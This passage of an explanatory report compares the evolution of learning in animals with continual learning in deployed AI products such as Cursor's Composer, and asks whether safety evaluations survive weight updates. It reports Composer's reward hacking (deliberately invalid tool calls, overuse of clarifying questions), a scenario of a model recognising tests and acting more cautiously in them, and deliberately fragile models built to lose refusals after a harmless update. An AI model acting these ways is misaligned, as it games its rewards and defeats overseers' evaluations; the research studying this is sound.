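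A second experiment concerned what animals learn. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink that makes them ill, but not one that comes with an electric shock to the feet. Psychologists call such a bias prepared learning. Dunlap and Stephens independently varied how reliable odours and colours were as signals for populations of flies. After 40 generations, flies learned better about odours than about colours if odours had been reliable for their population, and better about colours if colours had been reliable. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Unlike an explanation devised after the fact, the new experiment could have contradicted the theory. The evolved populations died out during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's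 *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, so nobody can now re-examine the flies.

How specialised learning becomes seems to depend on the case. Mery and Kawecki's flies also learned better than controls about apple and tomato jelly, and later about odours that preceded violent shaking. Burns and Saltz, however, found a mixed pattern in two closely related species. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many fruits, and *Drosophila sechellia* almost entirely on one toxic fruit. Only the specialist showed any learning in their tests, although the generalist might be expected to learn more. The specialist learned to avoid a taste that had been paired with quinine, as expected, but it also came to approach a visual pattern paired with quinine, which is hard to explain as an adaptation. The generalist can learn, since other researchers have trained it to avoid odours paired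 with electric shocks. Comparisons between living species are therefore weaker evidence for Stephens's theory than the selection experiments, in which the researchers knew what each population had experienced.

### What learning costs

Flies can become much better learners within twenty generations, yet wild flies have not already done so, probably because learning reduces fitness in other ways.

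Some disadvantages of learning come from inexperience. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and young birds often fail to find food. An animal that samples its options also loses what it could have gained by using the best one. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) includes this opportunity cost when comparing learners with foragers that follow fixed rules for leaving a patch. The first guess in the calculation above is a loss of this kind.

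Mery and Kawecki tested whether a greater ability to learn puts animals at a disadvantage even if they never use it. They put ten eggs from a population selected for learning ability or from a control population into a vial with ten eggs of a white-eyed strain, then counted the survivors by eye colour. With plenty of yeast to eat, selected and control larvae did equally well. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies about 55% in theirs. Crosses between different selected populations did just as badly, which rules out inbreeding as the explanation. The larvae competed before they had a chance to choose where to lay eggs, so the selected ones were at a disadvantage before they had used their learning ability.

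Using the ability to learn can also reduce reproduction. In another of Mery's experiments, flies had to learn every day for 24 days which jelly to avoid. Good learners laid fewer eggs than flies of the same populations that had nothing to learn. Poor learners showed no such decline, although they were exposed to just as much quinine, so the quinine was probably not responsible. Mery did not count deaths, and part of the decline may reflect flies that died early. The result suggests an upper limit on useful change within a life, because an animal that constantly has to relearn repeatedly suffers this reproductive loss.

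Kawecki reviews evidence that selection for learning can worsen other traits and that selection for other traits can worsen learning. Females from the populations selected for learning had lifespans 15% shorter than controls, and males 10% shorter. Flies that evolved to age more slowly were poor learners, and so were flies that evolved to grow on very poor food. The shorter lifespan may hardly matter in nature, where few flies live long enough to age, but the weakness of larvae under competition probably does.

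Results in other animals are less consistent. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps from lines selected for fast learning lived as long as controls under good conditions and did not differ from them in fat reserves, size or fecundity. The only sign of a cost was that their learning gradually returned to its original level once selection stopped. In *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. This is a correlation involving one kind of learning, but it is a reason not to assume that faster learning is always better.

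### Learning in a constant environment

If learning reduces fitness, it should not evolve where an inborn preference would do. Mery tested this by breeding each generation of flies from eggs laid on the same fruit, and learning ability still evolved. This may be because the populations had not yet evolved the best inborn preference, so learning could still compensate, as plasticity did for a time in the simulations by Rago and colleagues. Stephens's regions describe the expected end point of evolution, which populations may not reach during an experiment.

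Learning also affected how fast the inborn preference evolved. Some populations could learn from quinine which fruit to choose, while others could rely only on inborn preference. The opportunity to learn slowed the evolution of a preference for orange when orange was the right fruit, but sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple when pineapple was right.

Kawecki suggests that this happened because the flies already preferred orange at the start. When orange is the right choice, learning makes flies with weak and strong preferences for it behave more alike, so selection has less difference to act on. When pineapple is right, flies with a strong bias towards orange rarely try pineapple and learn little, while less biased flies try both and improve a good deal. Learning then magnifies the inborn difference between them. Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis, and other explanations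 remain possible.

### Learning rules that evolve in neural networks

Researchers can vary the environment far more finely in a simulation than in a fly cage. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) simulated agents that judge food from its ingredients. Each ingredient has a positive or negative value, and at any step the environment may switch to a second set of values. In the most extreme case, every good ingredient becomes as bad as it was good. A small network predicts the food's value by multiplying the amount of each ingredient by a weight and adding up the results. It then receives the true value plus random noise.

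The agents start life with weights halfway between the two environments. A rule with eight adjustable terms then changes the weights during life, and the learning rate η sets the size of the changes. After each generation, the simulation copies the best 10% of agents and fills the remaining places with mutated copies of them. For this task the rule always evolved to roughly the same form:

change in weights = η × ingredients × (value received − value predicted).

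The network corrects itself in proportion to its error. Because the value received includes noise, a high learning rate makes an agent quicker to follow real changes but also more easily misled by noise.

The learning rate that evolved rose with the difference between the two environments and fell as the noise increased. When the environments were fairly similar and the noise was strong, it fell to about zero, and the agents kept their average weights for life. The rate also depended on how often the environment switched. It was low when switches were rare, highest at an intermediate frequency, and zero when switches were very frequent.

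The last two results fit Stephens's argument that experience must predict the future to be worth using. But a learning rate can be low either because switches are so frequent that learning is useless, or because they are rare, in which case learning is valuable and a slow learner has time to reach accurate weights and then suffers little from noise. We therefore can't tell how much an organism depends on learning from how fast it learns.

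The evolved rule also depended on the task, and took a noticeably different form in the same environments when agents had to decide whether to eat a food instead of predicting its value. The researchers then gave the network a body that moved around and collected food. A second network, which did not learn, controlled the body. In one of these agents, the learned weights ran opposite to the true values of the ingredients, so good food received a low score. The agent still found good food because its second network had evolved to treat low scores as good.

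In the simulations in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing, 2017), agents can learn from the start, and the inborn trait from which learning begins evolves. Agents collect two types of food whose supply changes with the seasons. Each inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1, and being better at collecting one food means being worse at collecting the other. Without learning, the population split into two groups of specialists with aptitudes near 0 and 1. When agents could adjust their skill during their lives, they evolved intermediate aptitudes instead.

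An accompanying formula gives the reason. If both foods are equally common, and a learner can move its skill by up to δ in either direction, its fitness is

½ · min(1, a + δ)^q + ½ · min(1, 1 − a + δ)^q − cδ,

where c is the cost of plasticity and q determines how strongly success depends on skill. Take q = 2 and ignore the cost. Without learning (δ = 0), a specialist scores 0.50 and an agent in the middle 0.25. With δ = 0.2, the best aptitudes are 0.2 and 0.8, which score 0.58. With δ = 0.5, an agent in the middle can reach full skill at either food and scores 1.00, while one born a complete specialist scores only 0.63.

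In the model, δ depends on how fast agents learn relative to the length of a season. If agents learn too slowly, specialists remain the best type, and a range beyond 0.5 brings a penalty without any benefit. Bennati and colleagues conclude that when seasons change faster than a population can evolve, learning fits behaviour to the season and natural selection finds the starting point from which learning is easiest. The model is deliberately simple, and the formula assumes that agents switch skills without delay, representing slow learning only by a smaller δ.

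### Who benefits from learning

All of these results measure success by the descendants a learner leaves or by what it collects for itself. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, the quinine did not reduce the number of eggs, and the researchers moved the eggs they chose to the same cornmeal food whichever fruit they came from. A fruit was "right" only because the researchers bred from the eggs laid on it. Flies that learned which fruit was right had more descendants, but learning did not improve their own lives, and their daughters died sooner.

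Learning may even benefit one animal at another's expense. Zimmer (2014), in The New York Times, reported an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male fruit flies into monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and court several females. After a few dozen generations without this competition, the males had become worse at learning. If learning mainly helps a male win mates that another male would otherwise have had, selection can favour it even though the population produces no more offspring.

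## Whether deployment favours AI systems that keep learning

According to Premise 2, deployed AI systems will come to update their weights, because conditions after release fluctuate and developers' choices act like selection. Biological theory can help judge this prediction only if the theory's terms have counterparts in AI products.

### Genotypes, generations and cues

| Biological term | Counterpart in an AI product |
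|---|---|
| Genotype | What the developer releases and copies: the initial weights, the surrounding software and any update rule |
| Phenotype | How the system behaves at a given moment |
| Environment | The users, tasks and tools that the system meets |
| Cue | What the system responds to, such as a request, a retrieved document or a reward calculated from users' reactions |
| Agent of selection | What users actually need |
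| Generation | The time from the release of one named version to its replacement |
| Selection | Decisions by developers and customers to keep, copy or drop a version |

"Generation" is the hardest term to apply to AI systems. Cursor has released new checkpoints of Composer as often as every five hours. If each checkpoint is a generation, Composer is not plastic, because every checkpoint is frozen while people use it and the lineage is just evolving fast. If a generation runs from one named version, such as Composer 1.5, to the next, the checkpoints in between are stages in the development of one system, and Composer is plastic. Premise 2 depends on the longer generation, because otherwise the market would have no plastic types to favour. The longer generation also fits *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism.

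The cue and the agent of selection can differ here, as they do for insects that respond to day length. When a programmer keeps one of Composer's edits, that is a cue that the edit was good. But the edit's value ultimately depends on whether the code works, and a fault may not appear for months.

### Layers of plasticity

A frozen model is already plastic in the biologist's sense, although the argument treats it as the fixed type. Its output depends on its context, the text it receives as input, so the same weights produce different behaviour for different users. Weight updates only add further layers of plasticity.

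*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents (here, language models that carry out tasks in several steps), has a definition that covers these layers. In slightly simplified notation, it adds a second term to the earlier formula for an update rule:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(θ_n, s_n, e_n),

where s stands for whatever the system stores outside the weights θ, and e for new experience. In a frozen model only s can change.

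The context is the fastest layer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with first showing, in 2020, that large language models can learn from text in their input. Several models now accept one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless another part of the system saves it.

Stored memory and retrieval fill that gap. Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database and looks it up. ChatGPT and Gemini retrieve outside information when they search the web. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system that learns from feedback while its model stays frozen. After each episode, the system condenses the feedback into short written insights, stores them and retrieves those relevant to later episodes. With corrections as feedback, the success rate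 of one of the two models tested rose from 0.248 to 0.397.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. The smallest adapter, in which B is a single column and A a single row, has only 8,192 numbers to train, or 0.05% as many. A company can keep a separate adapter for every customer, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers adjust Gemini models with LoRA.

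Another example is Macaron V1, which the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab released in July 2026. According to *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), from the technology outlet Founder Park, the system combines a frozen model of 744 billion weights with four adapters of a billion weights each, for conversation, agent tasks, programming and user interfaces. Switching among the adapters resembles the water flea's response to a predator, since training has already produced every form the system can take. Only training an adapter on experience gathered after release would count as continual learning.

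Finally, a developer can update all the weights, as Cursor does with Composer. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model. The company updates Tab based on which suggestions users accept, and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

### Grain as a ratio

The useful measure of grain for an AI product is how long the product takes to adjust relative to the time between changes in its users' needs. If those needs change once a week, the product's adjustment time should be compared with one week.

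| How the product adjusts | Time it takes | Share of a one-week shift |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Seconds | Almost 0% |
| Updates to Tab's weights | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 1% |
| Updates to Composer's weights | 5 hours | 3% |
| Replacement by a new frozen version | 90 days | About 1,300% |

The environment of a frozen model that stays in use for 90 days therefore shifts about 13 times. That environment is fine-grained, and the model's weights cannot adjust to any of the shifts.

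In the earlier example of two alternating environments, a plastic type beat the specialists only if its response took less than 44% of the time between changes. By that standard, Composer's five-hour cycle can keep up with needs that last longer than about 11 hours, while a developer that only replaces frozen versions every 90 days can keep up with needs that last longer than about seven months. Weight updates would therefore be most useful for needs that last between 11 hours and seven months, because even Composer's cycle is too slow for shorter ones and ordinary releases are fast enough for longer ones.

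The exact limits depend on invented payoffs, so only the general pattern carries over. The calculation also assumes that Composer adjusts fully after a single update, but Jackson and colleagues report that its training signal is noisy and shows progress only in large batches. With weekly shifts, Composer could take at most 14 updates to adjust and still meet the 44% standard.

More seriously, the comparison leaves out context. A user who tells a frozen model about this week's needs can get suitable help at once. Weight updates have an advantage only if the change appears in neither the request nor the stored notes, or if including it every time takes too many resources.

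Weekly shifts are an assumption, but one industrial case has a known rate of change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, an average of one new configuration every two to three months. Older configurations stayed in production, so the models had to learn the new ones without getting worse on the old ones. There is often too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning reduced indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with alternatives, including separate models for each configuration.

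This case fits premise 2 better than chatbots do, because new conditions arrive regularly and persist, and an engineer can't explain a new product to a model that works from sensor readings. The case supports the claim that continual learning can be worth having, but not the claim that competition will make it common.

### Shared and separate errors

Every user of Composer gets the same weights. If misleading feedback makes an update worse, the update affects all of them at once, just as a cool summer misleads every butterfly that relies on day length. In the biological example, a cue needed to be 70% accurate when individuals shared the same errors, up from 50% when they didn't. If each user had a separate adapter, a mistake learned from one person's feedback would affect only that person.

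Adapters on the same base model still share many errors. Mind Lab, for example, trained 198 adapters for one model with the same goal and method, varying only the order of the data and which parts of it training ignored. On AIME24, a set of mathematics competition problems, a single adapter was right 36.44% of the time. Repeated sampling from one adapter raised this to 43.78%, and a majority vote among all 198 raised it to 48.67%. The vote's gain of about five points over repeated sampling suggests that the adapters make partly different mistakes. But the vote still failed on about half of the problems, so most of the adapters probably shared many errors. Adapters trained on different people's feedback might differ more.

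Updating separately for each user also has a drawback, because a personal adapter would have to learn from one person's interactions. Cursor draws on billions of tokens of interactions for each update, so one user's odd reactions hardly affect the result. Central updating makes errors less likely but spreads any that remain to everyone. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be a compromise between the two approaches.

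Shared errors should also do less damage to a product than to a lineage of animals, because a developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. Geometric mean fitness matters again if the losses are permanent, as when customers leave and don't return.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's work on Composer is a detailed public example of a large language model that keeps learning from its users. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's description of it to March 2026. The cycle has five steps:

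1. Software in the editor records how users react to the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. The company turns them into rewards, using signals such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.
3. It calculates how to change all the model's weights so as to earn more reward, and changes them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse.
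5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users, whose reactions supply the data for the next round.

Cursor also ran A/B tests on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report only these changes, not the underlying rates or the number of users, so it is hard to judge how much difference the updates made to a typical programmer.

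It is also unclear whether these gains are related to a changing environment. Cursor says it learns from real users because they are much harder to simulate than a computer, so simulated training sessions cannot fully reproduce them. A model trained on imperfect simulations could improve by learning from real users even if their needs never changed. Mery's flies may have evolved better learning in a constant environment for a similar reason. Cursor could test whether a changing environment matters by keeping one checkpoint frozen for several months and measuring whether users keep fewer of its edits over time.

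The speed of the cycle has a technical explanation too. Tab's training relies on the policy gradient theorem, which in its standard form is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ].

Here J is the average reward, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward for that action. The formula shows which way to change the weights, but the average must be over actions taken by the current model. After an update, the old data come from an earlier version of the model, so Cursor releases each checkpoint quickly to collect fresh data. Jackson and colleagues add that, for Composer, older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A five-hour cycle is therefore not evidence that users' needs change within days.

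Cursor also found Composer exploiting flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

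In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

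Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulations, because people trying to finish their work notice when a model is not helping. That is plausible for the clarifying questions, which quickly become annoying, but the argument applies less to faults that users can't see when they accept an edit.

Longer tasks will slow feedback. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works in the background may get feedback only every few hours or less often. Cursor expects this feedback to be clearer because users will judge finished work. In terms of plasticity theory, the cue would be more accurate but arrive later.

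SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026), and the editor has been called Grok Build since late November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained a later model, Grok 4.5, on data that included trillions of tokens from the editor. Models ordinarily learn from past users in this way, before release, so that each generation starts with better weights.

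### Which other products update their weights

Transformer reported in early 2026 that the weights of leading AI models are frozen once deployed. *Learning on the Job*, from July, describes agents whose models stay fixed or rarely change. Founder Park wrote the same month that no team had yet automated the whole loop of acting, gathering experience, finding a signal and updating the weights after deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) mentions recent research systems that update a deployed agent's weights. None of these sources describes a leading general-purpose model whose weights are updated this way, and such models probably still had frozen weights in late 2026.

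Google has published two designs that would build continued learning into the model. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger frozen model. The module updates its weights during use when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a network into fast layers, which change at once in response to new information, and slow layers, which change little and so protect older knowledge. This division resembles learning within a lifetime combined with slower change over generations.

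HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. The benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, doubted it was enough to solve the problem.

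New companies are also working on continual learning, mostly with adapters. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Founder Park calls it the company's first model for continual learning. It has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active at a time, and anyone can download it. The company presents Inkling as a good starting point for customers who want to train their own versions, rather than as the strongest model available or even the strongest with open weights. So Inkling is easy to update, but a copy's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further.

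The company's chief scientist, John Schulman, reported in 2025 that LoRA works as well as training all of a model's weights for most uses after initial training, and that even the smallest adapters suffice for reinforcement learning. Mind Lab found that LoRA also works for a model with about a trillion weights, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Using LoRA therefore reduces the compute needed for frequent updates. In July 2026 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab to build very large agents that learn continually at low cost, but it had not announced a product by the time of Founder Park's report.

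Learning after deployment is an older practice outside language models. Transformer cites social media algorithms, which adjust to users' interests in real time, as a partial example of systems that learn continuously. Users of a feed rarely explain what they want, so their behaviour is the main source of information, and new posts arrive every hour. Learning from use therefore suits a feed better than a chatbot, which can ask users what they want.

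### Whether memory and long context are enough

If frozen models can get most of the benefit of experience from their context and stored notes, developers have little reason to update weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform society even without continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has called its absence a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the problem may turn out to be easier than it looks.

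Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, 109 tasks in four settings: a code library with reported bugs, a set of apps for managing files, a simulated laboratory and a financial database with faulty queries. Within each setting, the tasks came one after another, in five random orders. The researchers scored the agent's 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from them, so any improvement came from experience with earlier tasks.

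Without learning, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Adding a selection of its own past attempts and their results to its context raised this to 49.4% with the best selection method. The researchers then also updated its weights through an adapter, using a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts with above-average rewards. This raised the success rate to 51.6%, so context alone accounted for 90% of the total gain.

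The weight updates seem to have improved how the agent used its memory. When the agent could see its past attempts, it looked up less information and finished sooner, but it often failed to inspect the current task or check its own work. Reinforcement learning partly restored these checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. Another method, which trains the model to imitate the answers it gives after a hint, had mixed effects, so not every kind of weight update is worth making.

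The experiment probably understates what weight updates can achieve over a long deployment. Each setting had between 21 and 44 tasks, whereas Cursor learns from billions of tokens at a time. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which weight updates did better than context on a task with adversarial instructions.

Mind Lab argues that the balance should shift towards updating the weights as experience accumulates. A system that stores its experience outside the weights has to read it again every time. As the store grows, the context gets longer, notes may contradict one another and each answer costs more. A note also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Founder Park describes FireAct, a 2023 project in which training a model on records of completed tasks cut the time per task from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds, partly because the model needed fewer examples in its context.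 Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, no reasonable number of which would turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters may therefore be too limited for large changes in skill, despite Schulman's results.

Founder Park suggests that facts can stay in the context or a database and proven procedures can become saved instructions or tools, while only changes in behaviour that recur and are fairly stable belong in the weights. This fits Stephens's principle that learning is beneficial when experience predicts the future, and it suggests that faster change does not generally strengthen the case for weight updates. If a company's coding rules stay the same for years, training them into an adapter saves the model from reading them thousands of times, but if they change every week, a note is easier to correct.

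The case for weight updates is stronger for robots. Shibhansh Dohare, who studies continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that many academics have robots in mind when they discuss the problem, because a robot can face far more kinds of situations than a text-only model. It may also be harder to write down what a robot has learned about gripping a wet glass than what an assistant has learned about a user's preferences.

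For language models, the evidence so far supports only a modest version of premise 2. Deployment favours systems that adjust to their users, but context and memory provide much of that adjustment without changing the weights. Updating the weights helps further where feedback is plentiful and what the system learns stays useful, as in Cursor's editor.

### Where the analogy with selection fails

Natural selection favours what works now, which in the simulations by Rago and colleagues could eliminate plasticity from a population that would need it later. Developers, however, can plan ahead. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes how users' ratings and A/B tests influence the next round of training, but Cursor's staff decide how to use this information. They also create difficult practice tasks, for example by deleting a feature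 from a working application and rewarding the model if the application passes its tests again. When models score around 90% on an evaluation, Robinson considers it time for a harder one. At the time of the talk, the team was also planning a larger model with knowledge beyond programming.

Much of Composer's progress has come from such planning. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor trained Composer 2 on a large amount of code and then on tasks in simulated editing sessions, so it evidently did not rely on its five-hour cycle alone. The gains on CursorBench are not directly comparable with those in the A/B tests, because the two measure different things.

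Developers can look ahead, so they may build systems that keep learning before doing so brings any advantage. Investors gave Thinking Machines Lab about $2 billion five months after its founding, a year before it released its first model. Developers may also decide against continual learning even if users would like it, because each update risks forgetting and adds the expense of new safety tests. Competition limits these choices, but less directly than predation by midge larvae determines which water fleas survive.

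Reward differs from fitness because someone chooses it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain this with a simplified reward for Tab: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the limit would be 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it too reflects a judgement about how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth.

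The Tab model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mainly stopped making suggestions that users didn't want. A company that valued accepted code more and interruptions less could have used the same feedback to train a different model.

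Nobody has to choose what counts as fitness, since a lineage that leaves more descendants becomes more common whether or not anyone approves. Cursor's model Composer earned more reward by making broken tool calls, but these would have made the product less useful and so less likely to survive in the market. Cursor could correct the reward once it noticed the problem. A reward can also benefit a company at its users' expense. Lambert would welcome continual learning if companies' incentives were better aligned with users' interests, but worries about giving fast, personalised feedback to systems that companies own.

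The last difference is inheritance. A fruit fly that learns to avoid a bitter jelly does not pass this knowledge to its offspring through its genes, but an update to Composer's weights reaches every user with the next release, and later checkpoints start from the updated weights.

This removes one of the main disadvantages of learning. In the earlier calculation with two foods, a learner had to guess on the first occasion of its life. If the better food usually stays the same (w = 0.95), a learner that lives for only two occasions has an average fitness of 1.46. If it could inherit what its parent last learned, the figure would be 1.82, the same as for a learner that lives much longer. Short lives would no longer favour inborn responses, and a new copy of an AI model would begin its first conversation with the benefit of earlier experience.

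Inheritance also preserves mistakes. If Cursor had not noticed that Composer was avoiding difficult edits, each new checkpoint would have inherited the habit, and users would have given feedback on a model that already had it. Personal adapters and stored notes are more like the fly's learning, because their contents stay with one user unless the developer copies them into the shared model.

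## How far a test of a frozen checkpoint holds after updates

According to Premise 3, nobody can rely on findings from a frozen checkpoint once the model starts updating. In a January 2026 post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez reasons that a report on a model is valid only while users are getting that same model. Once the model learns in use, the evaluation has what Barez calls a half-life.

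Barez describes three ways a test result for the imaginary coding assistant could stop being valid. The assistant's capabilities may grow as it learns how attacks work from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so a finding that it could give attackers only limited help would be out of date. Its refusals may weaken as users' objections teach it to say yes. It may also learn to recognise tests by their formal wording and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. In that case, even a fresh test of the current weights would be misleading, and testing more often could make matters worse because the model would also learn from the tests.

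Updates put safety training at risk because the weights that make a model refuse are among those that each update adjusts. Barez suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state, keeping detailed logs of what it has learned, separating the components that encode safety from those that learn, and certifying models continuously, with regulators seeing their behaviour in real time. Barez regards none of these remedies as fully developed, and thinks continual learning on the largest models is still some way off. The three scenarios are plausible, but they are not measurements, so they don't show how quickly or how often a test result stops holding.

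### Identical behaviour, different responses to an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, give the strongest formal argument for premise 3. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of a request x and an answer y that the model should never give to it, such as a question about making a bomb and usable instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if

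f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

Alignment after an update also depends on a set V of training examples. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where L measures the model's error on V and α is the step size. The model is robust to V if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, whatever the value of α. The requirement is weak in that it covers a single step, whereas continual learning involves many. It is also strict, since it includes steps far larger than a sensible developer would take.

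The theorem holds under mild conditions for any choice of O and V. Static alignment does not imply robustness to an update, and no black-box test, which sees only inputs and outputs, can certify that robustness, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions.

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and the same training step can then change their outputs by different amounts. Consider a tiny network with one weight in each of two layers, so that its output is w2 · w1 · x. If both weights are 1, it returns its input unchanged. It does the same if w1 is 10 and w2 is 0.1, so the two versions give the same output for every input. Suppose we train each version for one step on a single example, with input 1 and target 0.5, using squared error and a step size of 0.01. Each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other one. In the first version, both weights fall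 to 0.99, and the output falls from 1 to 0.98. In the second, w2 falls from 0.1 to 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

Bakman and colleagues do this with whole layers. They replace the weight matrices W1 and W2 with AW1 and W2A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The product W2W1 stays the same, so the network's answers do too, but its response to a training step changes. If the network has enough spare weights, they can choose A so that one step produces a particular forbidden answer. In a second theorem, they show that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way may grow in proportion to its number of spare weights.

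Likewise, two water flea clones may have equally short helmets in clean water but differ in what they grow near a midge larva.

To see whether language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of two small open models. They then applied one harmless update and tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. Each score for Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with three billion weights, is the share of responses that an automatic judge rated safe.

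| Llama 3.2 3B | Before the update | After general instructions | After instructions from another dataset | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Deliberately fragile version | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.223 | 0.923 |

The fragile version passed the initial test almost as well as the ordinary one, so a good score is weak evidence about a model that someone may have designed to fail later. The damage also went beyond harmful requests. After the same update on general instructions, another fragile version's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had begun to give dishonest answers.

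For the ordinary version, however, the original result was still an excellent guide after one update. The ordinary version of the other model, Mistral 7B, was somewhat less stable, falling from 0.852 to between 0.786 and 0.851, depending on the examples in the update. Even the largest of these drops was nothing like the collapse of the fragile versions.

The theorem and the fragile models show only that extreme fragility is possible. Bakman and colleagues say they do not know whether it arises naturally, though milder forms might, such as misbehaviour that appears after several harmless updates. They also concede that their fragile language models did not give exactly the same outputs as the ordinary ones. A sufficiently thorough test might therefore have told them apart, but they add that someone who knew the test questions could make a fragile model pass them.

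Evaluators who have the weights can still apply an update themselves and examine the result, or look inside the network. Bakman and colleagues call for both kinds of test. Their theorem therefore supports premise 3 as an objection to black-box tests of a single checkpoint, but not premise 4, which says that nothing done before deployment can fill the gap.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

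Most of the evidence on whether ordinary models lose their safety training comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen dataset. Like continual learning, fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already passed its tests, but a developer usually picks the data and can test the result before anyone uses it.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. Harmless, widely used datasets also weakened it, though less. Their experiments compared a model before and after one round of training, so they did not show the effect of successive rounds.

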